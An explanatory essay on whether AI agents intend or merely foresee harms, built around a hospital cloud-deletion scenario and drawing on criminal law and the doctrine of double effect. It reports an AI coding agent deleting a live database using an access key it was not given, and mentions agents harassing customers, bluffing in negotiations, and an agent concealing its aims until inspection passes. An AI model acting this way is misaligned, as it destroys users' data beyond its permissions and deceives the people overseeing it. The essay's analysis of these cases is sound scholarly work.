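# Intended and Merely Foreseen Harms in AI Models, and the Doctrine of Double Effect

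## What separates an intended harm from a foreseen one?

People who cause harm sometimes aim at it, and sometimes only expect it to result from pursuing something else. Criminal law and moral philosophy both distinguish these cases. In philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that someone may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when they could not permissibly cause it as a means to that end. AI models now act inside real computer systems, where they can do damage without anyone having told them to. This raises the questions of whether the distinction applies to them, and how to tell whether a given harm was intended or only foreseen.

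Suppose a hospital rents cloud computers and storage, and tells an AI agent (a language model that can run commands) to cut the monthly bill. The agent issues one delete command. The bill falls, and the only copy of some patient records is gone. Someone who checks afterwards would see the same command, missing records and smaller bill in each of three versions of this story.

In version A, the records sit on a storage volume, in effect a rented disk, and the provider charges for the disk regardless of what is on it. Deleting the volume ends the charge. The agent knew this would also destroy the records and went ahead, but deleting an empty volume would have saved just as much money.

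In version B, the records keep a costly service running. For example, the provider might operate a compliance archive and bill for it as long as any copy of the records exists. Losing the records is therefore the means of saving money, because the charge would continue if any copy survived.

In version C, the agent values the loss itself and would want it even if it brought no saving. Training that happened to reward emptied databases might produce such an agent without anyone intending it.

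An end is an outcome an agent aims at for its own sake. A means is an outcome the agent aims at because it helps bring about an end. A foreseen side effect is an outcome the agent expects its action to cause but doesn't aim at, either as an end or as a means. So the loss of the records is a side effect in A, a means in B and an end in C. The difference between A and B depends on how the agent believes the billing works. An agent that wrongly believed there was a compliance archive, and deleted the records to shut it down, would be a B agent even if the provider charged only for the disk.

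The philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew nearly the same distinctions in the eighteenth century, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He called a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. He called it only "obliquely" intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect was not among the causes. His example was William II of England, who died of a wound he received from Sir Walter Tyrrel while out hunting. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, it was an accident. If he aimed at a stag, seeing that he was as likely to kill the king, the case matches version A, except that Tyrrel sees only a likelihood where the hospital's agent is sure. If he killed the king in order to rob the body, it matches version B, and if he killed him from hatred, for the pleasure of destroying him,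 it matches version C. Bentham also allowed for two motives at work together, so a real AI model may not fit neatly into one version.

An agent can aim at something without liking it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses the stock example of a dental patient who aims at an extraction to avoid toothache later, though hardly anyone wants an extraction for itself. A version B agent could likewise rate the loss of the records as bad and still intend it.

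The adverb "intentionally" causes a different confusion, because it can describe harms that the agent did not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Similarly, in Version A, it would be ordinary English to say that the agent destroyed the records intentionally, even though their loss was a side effect.

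### Accidents, errors and bad luck

In all three versions the agent expects the loss. An accident, here, is a harm the agent did not foresee, perhaps because it thought the volume was empty or that another copy existed. An error is a misreading of the task. An agent told to clear out what the hospital no longer needs might conclude that this includes the records of discharged patients. It may foresee the loss, and even aim at it, because it believes the hospital asked for it. A harm can be both an accident and an error, since the first concerns what the agent expected to happen and the second what it thought people wanted.

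Cowley (2013), in *Responsibility for mistakes*, introduces a similar contrast with a story by the philosopher J. L. Austin. A man decides to shoot his donkey, takes aim, and finds that he has killed his neighbour's. He shot it by mistake, because he hit the donkey he aimed at but had mistaken it for his own. If he instead aims at his own donkey and the donkeys move as he fires, he shoots his neighbour's by accident.

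Something close to the hospital case happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test version of the software. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The backups were also deleted, though the cloud provider later restored the data. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not understood the command before running it. Taken at face value, that describes an accident. But it is weak evidence of what went on before the deletion, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to an aggrieved customer, and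 language models readily produce apologies.

Writers on AI failures sometimes use "intent" to mean the human operator's intent rather than the agent's. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to the people who run them, lists "goal misinterpretation" and "harmful intermediate objectives" as separate failures, which is roughly the distinction between an error and a harmful means. It classifies both as unintentional harm because the operator did not intend either. In one of its examples, an agent instructed to stop customers from cancelling discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. By the definitions above, the agent intended the pressure on customers even though the operator did not.

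A single bad run may also reflect no stable aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same task and split their errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes. They measure incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. In the hospital case, a run scores 1 if the records are lost and 0 if they survive, and the target is 0. If the agent loses the records in a fraction p of runs, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that destroys the records in all of thirty runs has an incoherence of 0, while for one that destroys them in three of thirty it is 0.9, and running that second agent again will usually avoid the loss.

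The tested models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. These were 2025 models working mostly on exam questions and coding problems, so the numbers may not apply to a current agent with access to a hospital's cloud account. The warning against inferring a goal from one deletion still applies. But repeated runs would not distinguish versions A, B and C, because agents of all three would delete the records every time and score 0.

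### What there is to see inside a network

Courts have to infer a person's intentions from the outside. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who reminded a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look into his mind, and replies that algorithms "can be peered into". This is true of some programs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points to an older style of agent that derives its decisions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which makes it straightforward to check for a given intention. Agents produced by machine learning contain no explicit list of intentions to check.

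A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, carried out by units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on some simple function of the sum, often the sum itself with anything negative replaced by zero. For example, if a neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 receives 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and it passes on 0. If it receives 2 and 0, it passes on 1. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, but its activation changes. A network's activations are all the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A large language model has billions of weights. Its last step gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the hospital agent writes its delete command one fragment at a time.

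The weights start out random and are set by training. A training program compares the network's output with the real continuation of a text, or scores its attempt at a task, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that developers design only this process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that it produces. Nobody types in a goal, and goals that lead to the same behaviour earn the same score. If every training exercise had involved a bill that fell when the records vanished, agents of all three versions could have earned full marks.

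A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead of studying neurons one by one. A feature is a pattern in activations, usually across many neurons, that researchers associate with a concept such as "medical record". They also train probes, which are simple classifiers that each read one piece of information from activations. To make one for the hospital agent, a researcher could run the model on a few hundred stories in which records disappear and a few hundred in which they survive, save the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two sets.

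If the probe also works on new stories, the information is there in the activations. Whether the model uses it is another matter. Probes pick up correlations rather than causes, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, and this one may have learned to spot the word "delete". (Their review mentions image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.)

The agents in A, B and C all expect the records to disappear, so even a flawless probe for that expectation should detect it in all three. They differ in the part that the expected loss plays in the choice of action, which is a matter of how one piece of the computation affects another. The weights and the input together determine everything the network computes, including this effect, but nobody can trace the whole computation in a large model. In November 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of this kind of research,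 still described it as confined to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

### What depends on the answer

The three agents behave differently when circumstances change. If the provider offers to copy the records to free storage first, the version A agent has no reason to object, though it also has no reason to make the effort unless it gives the records some weight. The version B agent has to refuse or delete the copy as well, because any surviving copy keeps the archive on the bill. If the archive gains an off switch, the version B agent uses it and leaves the records alone, while the version C agent still deletes them. If there is no bill to cut, only the version C agent has a reason to delete anything. These predictions assume that the agent is competent and isn't hiding its aims. A version C agent that expected an inspection might accept the backup and wait.

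*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), groups risks by the countermeasures they call for. It defines a "mistake" as a harm the AI did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. To prevent mistakes, it suggests more capable models, staged deployment, automatic checks on the safety of each action, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. "Misalignment" is harm that the AI knowingly causes against the developer's intent. To address misalignment, the paper suggests better oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

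That line separates knowing from not knowing, so A, B and C all fall on the same side. The hospital needs a finer distinction, because the three versions respond differently to the same safeguards. Requiring the system to back up every volume before deleting it would completely solve the problem in version A. In version B, the same rule would give the agent one more copy to delete, so the hospital would have to change the billing or train the agent to leave the records alone even when deleting them would save money. In version C, locking these particular records would protect them, but the agent would still have the goal of deleting them.

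Blame for now falls on people, since an algorithm has no legal personhood and cannot commit a crime. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests holding makers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental. There is little moral disagreement about version C. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect takes it as widely accepted that aiming at harm to someone as an end is wrong. People disagree more about A and B. In the standard pair of cases, from the encyclopedia's current entry, *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and another hits a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people condemn only the first bomber.

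Courts, moral philosophers and machine-learning researchers ask related but different questions about such harms. A criminal court asks whether the accused had the state of mind that the offence requires, which may be purpose or only knowledge. A moral philosopher asks whether the act was permissible, and the doctrine of double effect sets further conditions, including that the good be proportionate to the harm. A machine-learning researcher asks what in the network produced the deletion and what the network will do next. Their answers can easily differ. In version A, a court might treat the certain loss of the records almost as severely as if the agent had aimed at it. A philosopher might excuse a side effect of that size if it were needed for a large enough good, but a smaller cloud bill is hardly that. The engineer would turn on automatic backups so that the records could be recovered.

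## How does criminal law separate purpose from knowledge, and do its terms fit AI models?

Most serious crimes require both an act and a particular state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". The same death can be murder, manslaughter or no crime at all depending on what the killer wanted and expected, so criminal lawyers have had to define intention more exactly than most people need to.

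The clearest definitions are in the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures to adapt. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962. Section 2.02 defines four levels of culpability. A person causes a result purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have. Many states have adopted some version of this scheme, though Ashton notes that federal crimes have no equivalent written definitions.

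Suppose a human administrator had deleted the hospital's records. In version A, they only want to stop paying for the volume but know that deleting it will destroy the records, so they destroy the records knowingly. In version B, losing the records is what saves the money, so they destroy them purposely. In version C, they want the records gone for its own sake, and they also act purposely, because the Code does not distinguish between a means and an end. An administrator who thought there was a one-in-three chance that no other copy existed, and deleted the volume anyway to save a few dollars, would be reckless. One who never thought to check would be negligent if a reasonable administrator would have checked.

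English courts also treat the means to an end as intended. In R v Smith (1960), the defendant had bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. His plan required a corrupt deal, however good his reasons for wanting one. An administrator in version B likewise could not argue in their defence that they cared only about what came afterwards.

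A person can act with the purpose of causing a result even if it is unlikely. Ashton borrows an example from the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler, in which an assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits his target, he intended to, and any other rule would let people attempt unlikely harms with impunity. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person in England can even intend an impossible result, provided they thought it was possible. Knowledge, by contrast, requires the result to be almost certain, whatever the person's aim.

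### The English cases

England has no such code, and its judges developed the law of intention mostly in murder appeals, because murder requires proof of an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. In DPP v Smith (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intended a foreseeable result if it was the natural consequence of the act. The test was what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the jury did not have to ask what the defendant had actually foreseen. The rule blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. Since then the test has been subjective, meaning that it depends on what the accused actually had in mind.

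The House of Lords returned to the problem in Moloney (1985), in which a young man had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest over who was quicker with a shotgun. Lord Bridge advised judges not to elaborate on what intent means and to leave it to "the jury's good sense". In the rare cases that needed more guidance, he suggested asking whether the defendant had foreseen death or serious injury as a natural consequence. That phrase was too loose, because a consequence can be natural without being likely. A year later, in Nedrick, the Court of Appeal replaced "natural consequence" with "virtual certainty". The defendant had set fire to a house, killing a child, and said he had only meant to frighten the woman who lived there. The House of Lords adopted the new wording in Woollin (1999), where a father had thrown his baby son against a hard surface in a rage. Under this test, a jury may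 not find that someone intended a death they did not aim at unless it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

English lawyers call this oblique intent, after Bentham's "obliquely", though he applied the word to consequences that were merely likely. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He would presumably be content if all the passengers survived, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

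Suppose the bomb in that example is home-made and has a one-in-ten chance of going off. The probability that the passengers die is then only about 0.1, far from virtual certainty, but it is close to 1 if the bomb works. On a literal reading of Woollin, someone who made a sufficiently unreliable bomb would escape a finding of intent. In 1993 the Law Commission therefore proposed a conditional test of whether the person knows that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events if they succeeded in their purpose. Software agents need the same conditional test because they often try commands without knowing whether they have permission to run them. A version A agent that gives its delete command a one-in-ten chance of working still expects the records to be lost if it achieves the saving.

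### Where the line decides a case

For most offences, the difference between purpose and knowledge doesn't matter. The Model Penal Code defines murder to include killing purposely or knowingly, and an English jury can convict the insurance bomber based on oblique intent.

The exceptions are few. In United States v. Bailey (1980), the Supreme Court mentioned attempt, conspiracy and treason, which requires the government to show a purpose to aid the enemy. Someone who attempts a crime may have done nothing harmful yet, so their aim may be all that separates them from an innocent person. In Mohan (1976), an English appeal about a driver who had driven at a policeman, the judge described the intent needed for an attempt as "a decision to bring about" the offence, as far as the accused can, whether or not they desire the result. But the line is not entirely firm even for attempt, because the Code's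 definition also covers a person who acts in the belief that their conduct will cause the result. If the insurance bomber's bomb had been well made but had failed by a fluke, he would be guilty of attempted murder under the Code, even though the passengers' deaths were never his object.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes a federal statute that comes fairly close to the hospital case. It applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program" and as a result "intentionally causes damage". The Model Penal Code takes "intentionally" to mean "purposely". If a court read the statute this way, it could convict a human administrator in versions B and C, assuming the administrator had no authority to delete the records, but it would have to acquit on this charge in version A. Federal courts are free to read "intentionally" more broadly.

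This makes the prosecutor's task easier than the philosopher's. Ashton points out that to prove oblique intent, a prosecutor doesn't have to identify what the accused was aiming at, beyond showing that the aim was separate from the harm and was not to avoid it. Ashton also expects algorithms to cause criminal kinds of harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a single objective with little common sense. If that is right, courts would most often have to decide whether an AI agent foresaw the loss, and the difference between versions A and B would seldom come up.

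### Certain harm in a good cause

A strict virtual-certainty test would seem to make some doctors murderers. In 1957 John Bodkin Adams, an English doctor, stood trial for murdering Edith Morrell, an elderly patient to whom he had given morphine and heroin. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that doctors have no special defence but may do what is "proper and necessary to relieve pain" even if it incidentally shortens life. The jury acquitted Adams.

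The verdict is poor evidence for the principle. The prosecution argued that Adams had killed for an inheritance, but its case collapsed when the defence produced the nurses' notebooks, which recorded much smaller doses than the prosecution had assumed. Devlin's direction has lasted, and the House of Lords later approved it, but it is hard to reconcile with Woollin. A doctor who knows that a dose will certainly hasten death seems to satisfy the virtual-certainty test, and an intention to hasten death is an intention to kill. One answer is that Woollin permits a jury to find intention but does not oblige it to, which makes the doctor's good purpose part of what intention means. Another is that the doctor does intend the death in the law's extended sense but has a legal excuse, which keeps the definition of intention and adds an exception.

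Ashton cites a different exception from the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith. A father trapped with his child in a burning house throws the child from a window, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the fire would kill the child. Under Smith's rule, someone who acts in order to avoid a result cannot also obliquely intend it. The father is trying to save the child from death or serious injury, so he does not intend serious injury even though he is certain of it.

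Smith's rule covers the father but not the doctor, who gives morphine to stop pain rather than to prevent a death. The rule would also cover an agent that wiped one ward's storage to stop ransomware from destroying every patient's records, including that ward's. The version A agent has no such defence, because losing the records does not protect any records. Both exceptions resemble the doctrine of double effect, but a criminal court can use them without deciding whether the doctrine is sound as moral philosophy.

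### When the agent is not a person

No court can convict the hospital's agent of a crime. Mukherjee and Chang point to statutes in Idaho and Utah that rule out legal personhood for AI, and the law generally treats an AI system as property. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the human safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. With AI models, then, purpose and knowledge can describe how a system came to do harm, or be part of the evidence about the people who built and deployed it.

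The descriptions are useful even without a trial. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about agents that take actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans", and discuss how to design agents that obey the law. But whether an action would be illegal often depends on the actor's state of mind. An administrator who accidentally deletes the only copy of some records, for example, may commit no crime. Designing an agent to obey criminal law therefore requires either a machine counterpart of mens rea or a rule that works without one.

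In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) prefer not to base liability on an AI program's actual intentions. In their view, AI programs, "at least the ones we currently have", do not have intentions in the way humans do, and if liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with a program. They propose instead that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human, they propose that courts ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

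Ayres and Balkin have a good argument for this. Subjective tests exist largely to protect people's freedom. In Counterman v. Colorado, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had understood that he was frightening someone, partly because fear of wrongful conviction keeps people from saying lawful things. A program has no liberty to lose, and fear of prosecution will not silence it. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin think it is pointless to ask whether the model knew the list was false. They would ask whether its designers had tested it properly and filtered its output, as one would with a defective product. A user who sets out to obtain defamatory material and publishes it is different, because the user has intentions. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) reaches a similar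 position from machine learning, noting that intent is hard to define in terms of a network's weights. Rane mentions a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot without having to ask what the chatbot meant.

The presumption about foreseeable consequences is close to the rule in DPP v Smith that Parliament rejected. Ayres and Balkin could fairly answer that Parliament was protecting human defendants, and that no human is on trial here. Their proposal still has two drawbacks. If courts applied it in criminal law, engineers could go to prison for carelessness where other defendants could be convicted only if they knew what they were doing. (Both of the article's worked examples, defamation and copyright, are civil.) It would also treat Versions A, B and C, and any accident that someone should have foreseen, as the same. That may be adequate for deciding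 who compensates the hospital, but the hospital would not learn what kind of agent it has.

### Beliefs, desires and plans

Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, think it is worth knowing what an AI system knew and intended when it caused harm. They describe two deaths. In the first, a medical robot follows the standard protocol and the patient dies of an allergy the robot did not know about. In the second, the robot knows about the allergy and gives the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of an expensive treatment. Preventing deaths like the first means giving the robot better knowledge or fewer tasks. Preventing deaths like the second would only require stopping the robot from adopting such a plan, without removing any of its abilities.

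Lagioia and Sartor divide mens rea into awareness and will. Awareness means taking in facts, making sense of them and projecting what will happen next, and they argue that machines already do all three. For will, they use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a plan, which underlies an older style of AI agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Their example is a bot told to find the cheapest copy of a song within fifteen minutes. When the time is up, the bot believes one seller is cheapest and has selected a plan to buy from that seller, and they see no reason not to call this an intention.

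Lagioia and Sartor's more general definition of a goal is the relevant one for systems without explicit intentions, such as language models, because it does not depend on how the system is built. On this definition, a system has a goal if it has an internal state that makes it tend to achieve some result while the state lasts, and if it drops or changes that state once it achieves the result. A neural network could in principle meet this definition, but the state is hard to find.

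The trial judge in Moloney told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head, so they should judge his intent by what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. Ashton replies that algorithms can be inspected, which mainly helps to establish foresight. If a program calculates the probability that the records will vanish, an investigator can read the number instead of guessing what a reasonable program would have expected. But Ashton notes that a program might carry a conveniently low estimate and so escape a test that depends on what it foresaw, and that many programs make no explicit predictions at all. A common kind of game-playing program learns which moves tend to succeed without learning to predict what they lead to. Ashton also writes formal definitions of intent that a program could be tested against, but the right quantities are difficult to obtain for those tests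 too.

Lagioia and Sartor warned in 2019 that inspection might fail for deep neural networks. They consider two other kinds of proof. The system could report on its own states, but it might lie when the truth would disadvantage it. Or a court could presume that agents intend whatever they foresaw as highly likely. The paper applies this presumption to machines and concludes that a system able to predict the outcomes of its actions can intend those outcomes. That goes too far, because a chess program may foresee that its attack will lose a pawn without the loss being part of its plan. Foresight is good evidence of knowledge, and knowledge is enough for many crimes, but under this presumption every harm that a system foresaw as highly likely would count as intended.

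### Punishing the machine

In 2014 a group of artists gave a bot called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to make random purchases on a dark-web marketplace. It bought fake designer jeans, 200 cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills, among other things, and the artists exhibited everything in Switzerland. The authorities seized the bot and the exhibits, then dropped the case three months later and returned the bot. Because the bot chose at random, it can hardly have had the purpose of buying drugs, though its makers knew what sort of marketplace it was buying from.

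In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) change the story. Their "Random Shopper" buys necessities for student rooms, learns from its users that people understand necessities broadly, and one day orders ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They use the term "Hard AI Crime" for a case like this, in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

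The case for punishing an AI relies on a comparison with corporations, which courts regularly convict even though they have no minds. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, its best-known defender, sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI. Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing an AI might deter others and would express public condemnation, and they do not think its lack of a human mind rules punishment out. Lagioia and Sartor argue that a machine's inability to feel that anything is wrong does not rule it out either, since the law generally holds psychopaths responsible if they know the facts and the rules, whatever they feel.

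A company has money to lose and managers who can change how it behaves. An AI system usually has neither, so a penalty against it would fall on whoever owns or uses it, including people who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch list this among the drawbacks of punishing AI, along with conceptual confusion and the chance that treating machines as culpable would lead to demands that they also have rights. They oppose punishment because they think modest changes to the criminal law for people, with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less upheaval. The gap they identified remains, and Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, were still asking how the law should respond to harms that no human planned or could foresee.

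### Tracing intent back to people

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that lawyers have been asking the wrong question about machine intent, because the law uses intent to decide who is bound and who is to blame, not to describe someone's inner life. In the contracts case Lucy v. Zehmer, a man who claimed he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke had to sell it, because the other party could reasonably take him at his word. Courts also convict corporations by adding together what different employees knew. Gervais and Nay would use intent in the same way for AI. A court could treat an agent's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the human or company behind it responsible.

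Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that current agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system in a test environment where software packages went missing, file permissions failed, network ports were already in use and settings became corrupted halfway through. Across fifty trials with different mixtures of these faults, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, sometimes switching programming language, and never swapped its task for an easier one, even when it gave up. It finished most often when all four kinds of fault were present at once, which they attribute to the agent abandoning hopeless approaches sooner.

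In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. The agents came up with contract terms that nobody had given them, and bluffed by inventing budget ceilings and cost limits.

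Finding no change of task in fifty trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested, and a coding agent designed and ran the experiments with little human steering. A more serious limit is that persistence, which courts treat as a sign of purpose, shows that the agent was plainly after a working server but not whether it intended the side effects of building one. Agents in versions A and B would both persist in cutting the hospital's bill, and they would behave differently only if the obstacle protected the records but not the charge. The bluffing is stronger evidence of purpose, since an invented budget ceiling has no obvious use except to move the price. Even so, a model trained on thousands of human negotiations might produce such a line out of habit. Testing whether it stops when bluffing no longer helps could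 help distinguish purpose from habit.

Gervais and Nay use the results more modestly, as evidence about people. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and published experiments make it harder for a company to claim that it did not know agents would keep working around obstacles. If the hospital had seen such results and still gave its agent permission to delete anything, with no backups, a prosecutor could argue that it consciously disregarded the risk. Deliberately avoiding such tests might not protect it, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Critics object that treating machine behaviour as intentional effectively makes the machine a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that a finding of intent for one legal purpose does not carry over to others, gives the machine no rights, and leaves responsibility with the human principal. They are cautious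 about using criminal law and would keep it as a backstop to civil liability and regulation.

Gervais and Nay hold that someone who delegates more discretion to an AI agent takes on more of the risk. Mukherjee and Chang are less confident that existing law makes anyone responsible for what the agent does. They answer that legal agency requires two persons who both consent to it, and that an agent's independence makes it harder to show that its user controlled or foresaw its actions. Each side is partly right, depending on the area of law. American statutes already bind a company to contracts that its software makes, but no comparable statute supplies a missing mens rea in a criminal trial.

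They propose treating features of the machine as evidence about its makers. The goals a system is built to pursue are evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of foresight, and its safeguards show how much care the makers took. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection is direct evidence that its developers intended infringement. If developers tell a system to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences and it produces harmful content, that suggests recklessness or negligence. A log showing that the system predicted the harm would serve as evidence in the same way as a car maker's internal memo about a dangerous fuel tank.

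This works best when someone chose the goal. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goal-directedness as the encoded will of its human creators, but in version C no creator chose the goal, so the agent is at most evidence of careless training. The argument from prediction also needs care. If the hospital's agent recorded that it was about to delete the only copy, and no one read the record, the agent foresaw the loss but the hospital did not. Mukherjee and Chang say the makers have "constructive knowledge" in such cases, meaning the law treats them as knowing what they should have known. But the Code's definition of knowledge requires actual awareness, so a prosecutor could not prove from the log alone that the people knew.

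Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, prefer to measure a system before it does any harm. They propose scoring it from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (how far it acts on its own initiative), commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores and tightening human oversight as the average rises. In their example, a contract-drafting assistant scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five bands. They say the method still needs validation. The average may well be useful for deciding how closely to watch an agent, but it hides differences that matter in criminal law. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, in the same band as the contract assistant, although a system that foresees nothing cannot knowingly cause harm.

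## What does the doctrine of double effect allow, and why is it disputed?

The doctrine began as an answer to a question about self-defence. Augustine had written that nobody may kill merely to avoid being killed, unless as a soldier or a public official. Thomas Aquinas replied in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". He must use no more force than he needs, because even a well-meant act is unlawful if it is out of proportion to its end. Aquinas allowed only people acting with public authority for the common good to intend to kill an attacker.

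Theologians disagree about how much of the modern doctrine this passage contains. Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, traces the dispute to the Latin verb *intendere*. If Aquinas used it only for a person's final end, he would have let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means, which the modern doctrine forbids. Mangan points out that Aquinas, in the same article, allows officials to "intend" a killing for the public good, and so as a means. That is a good reason to think the word covers means in the rest of the article too.

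Mangan also gives the usual modern statement of the doctrine. A person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold. The action must be good or at least neutral in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. There must be a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect. An action usually meets both of the middle two conditions or neither, but it can meet only one when the agent is wrong about how the world works. The agent that wrongly believes in a compliance archive breaks the second condition, because it intends the loss of the records as a means, but not the third, because the loss brings about nothing good.

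Many writers add that the agent must try to minimize the harm. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the customary law of war, which requires attackers to take precautions and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. The law also requires each side to move civilians under its control away from military targets where feasible. A bomber who skipped the precautions and the warning could not defend himself by saying he never aimed at civilians.

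The version A agent therefore fails the doctrine's test for two reasons: a smaller bill is too slight a good, and the agent could have copied the records first. The doctrine separates version A from version B only when the good at stake is much larger. Suppose the software that runs the hospital's ventilators has run out of storage, and there is no time to copy anything. One agent deletes the volume to make room. Another deletes the records because losing them will trigger an emergency restart that brings the ventilators back. A strict reading of the four conditions permits the first deletion but forbids the second.

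Few people would want the ventilators to stay off in either case, and a defender of the doctrine can agree. In the encyclopedia's entry, the doctrine covers only certain grave harms, such as death, and surgeons may amputate a limb as a means of saving a life. Losing records is probably more like losing the limb. Traditional Catholic writers absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions often require only a stronger justification for causing a harm as a means than for causing it as a side effect, and that kind of rule is easier to apply to records.

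### The two bombers

Defenders of the doctrine usually begin with the example of two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. The strategic bomber, whom some writers call the tactical bomber, typically targets a munitions factory with civilians living nearby.

In his 1981 lectures *Morality and Consequences*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to say exactly how the two men's states of mind differ. He proposed asking whether each man would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else changes in the bomber's beliefs. If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still believes that the raid will lower morale, so both men fly. If everything connected with the deaths changes, both stay at home, because the terror bomber would no longer expect the raid to lower morale and the strategic bomber would infer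 that a raid that killed nobody must have missed the factory.

The question separates the two bombers only if we imagine changing the deaths and what they would cause, but not what leads to them. The terror bomber would then expect morale to hold and call off the raid, while the strategic bomber would still fly because he would expect to destroy the factory. The same question separates the hospital's agents. If the records were somehow going to survive the deletion, the version A agent would still go ahead and the version B agent would not.

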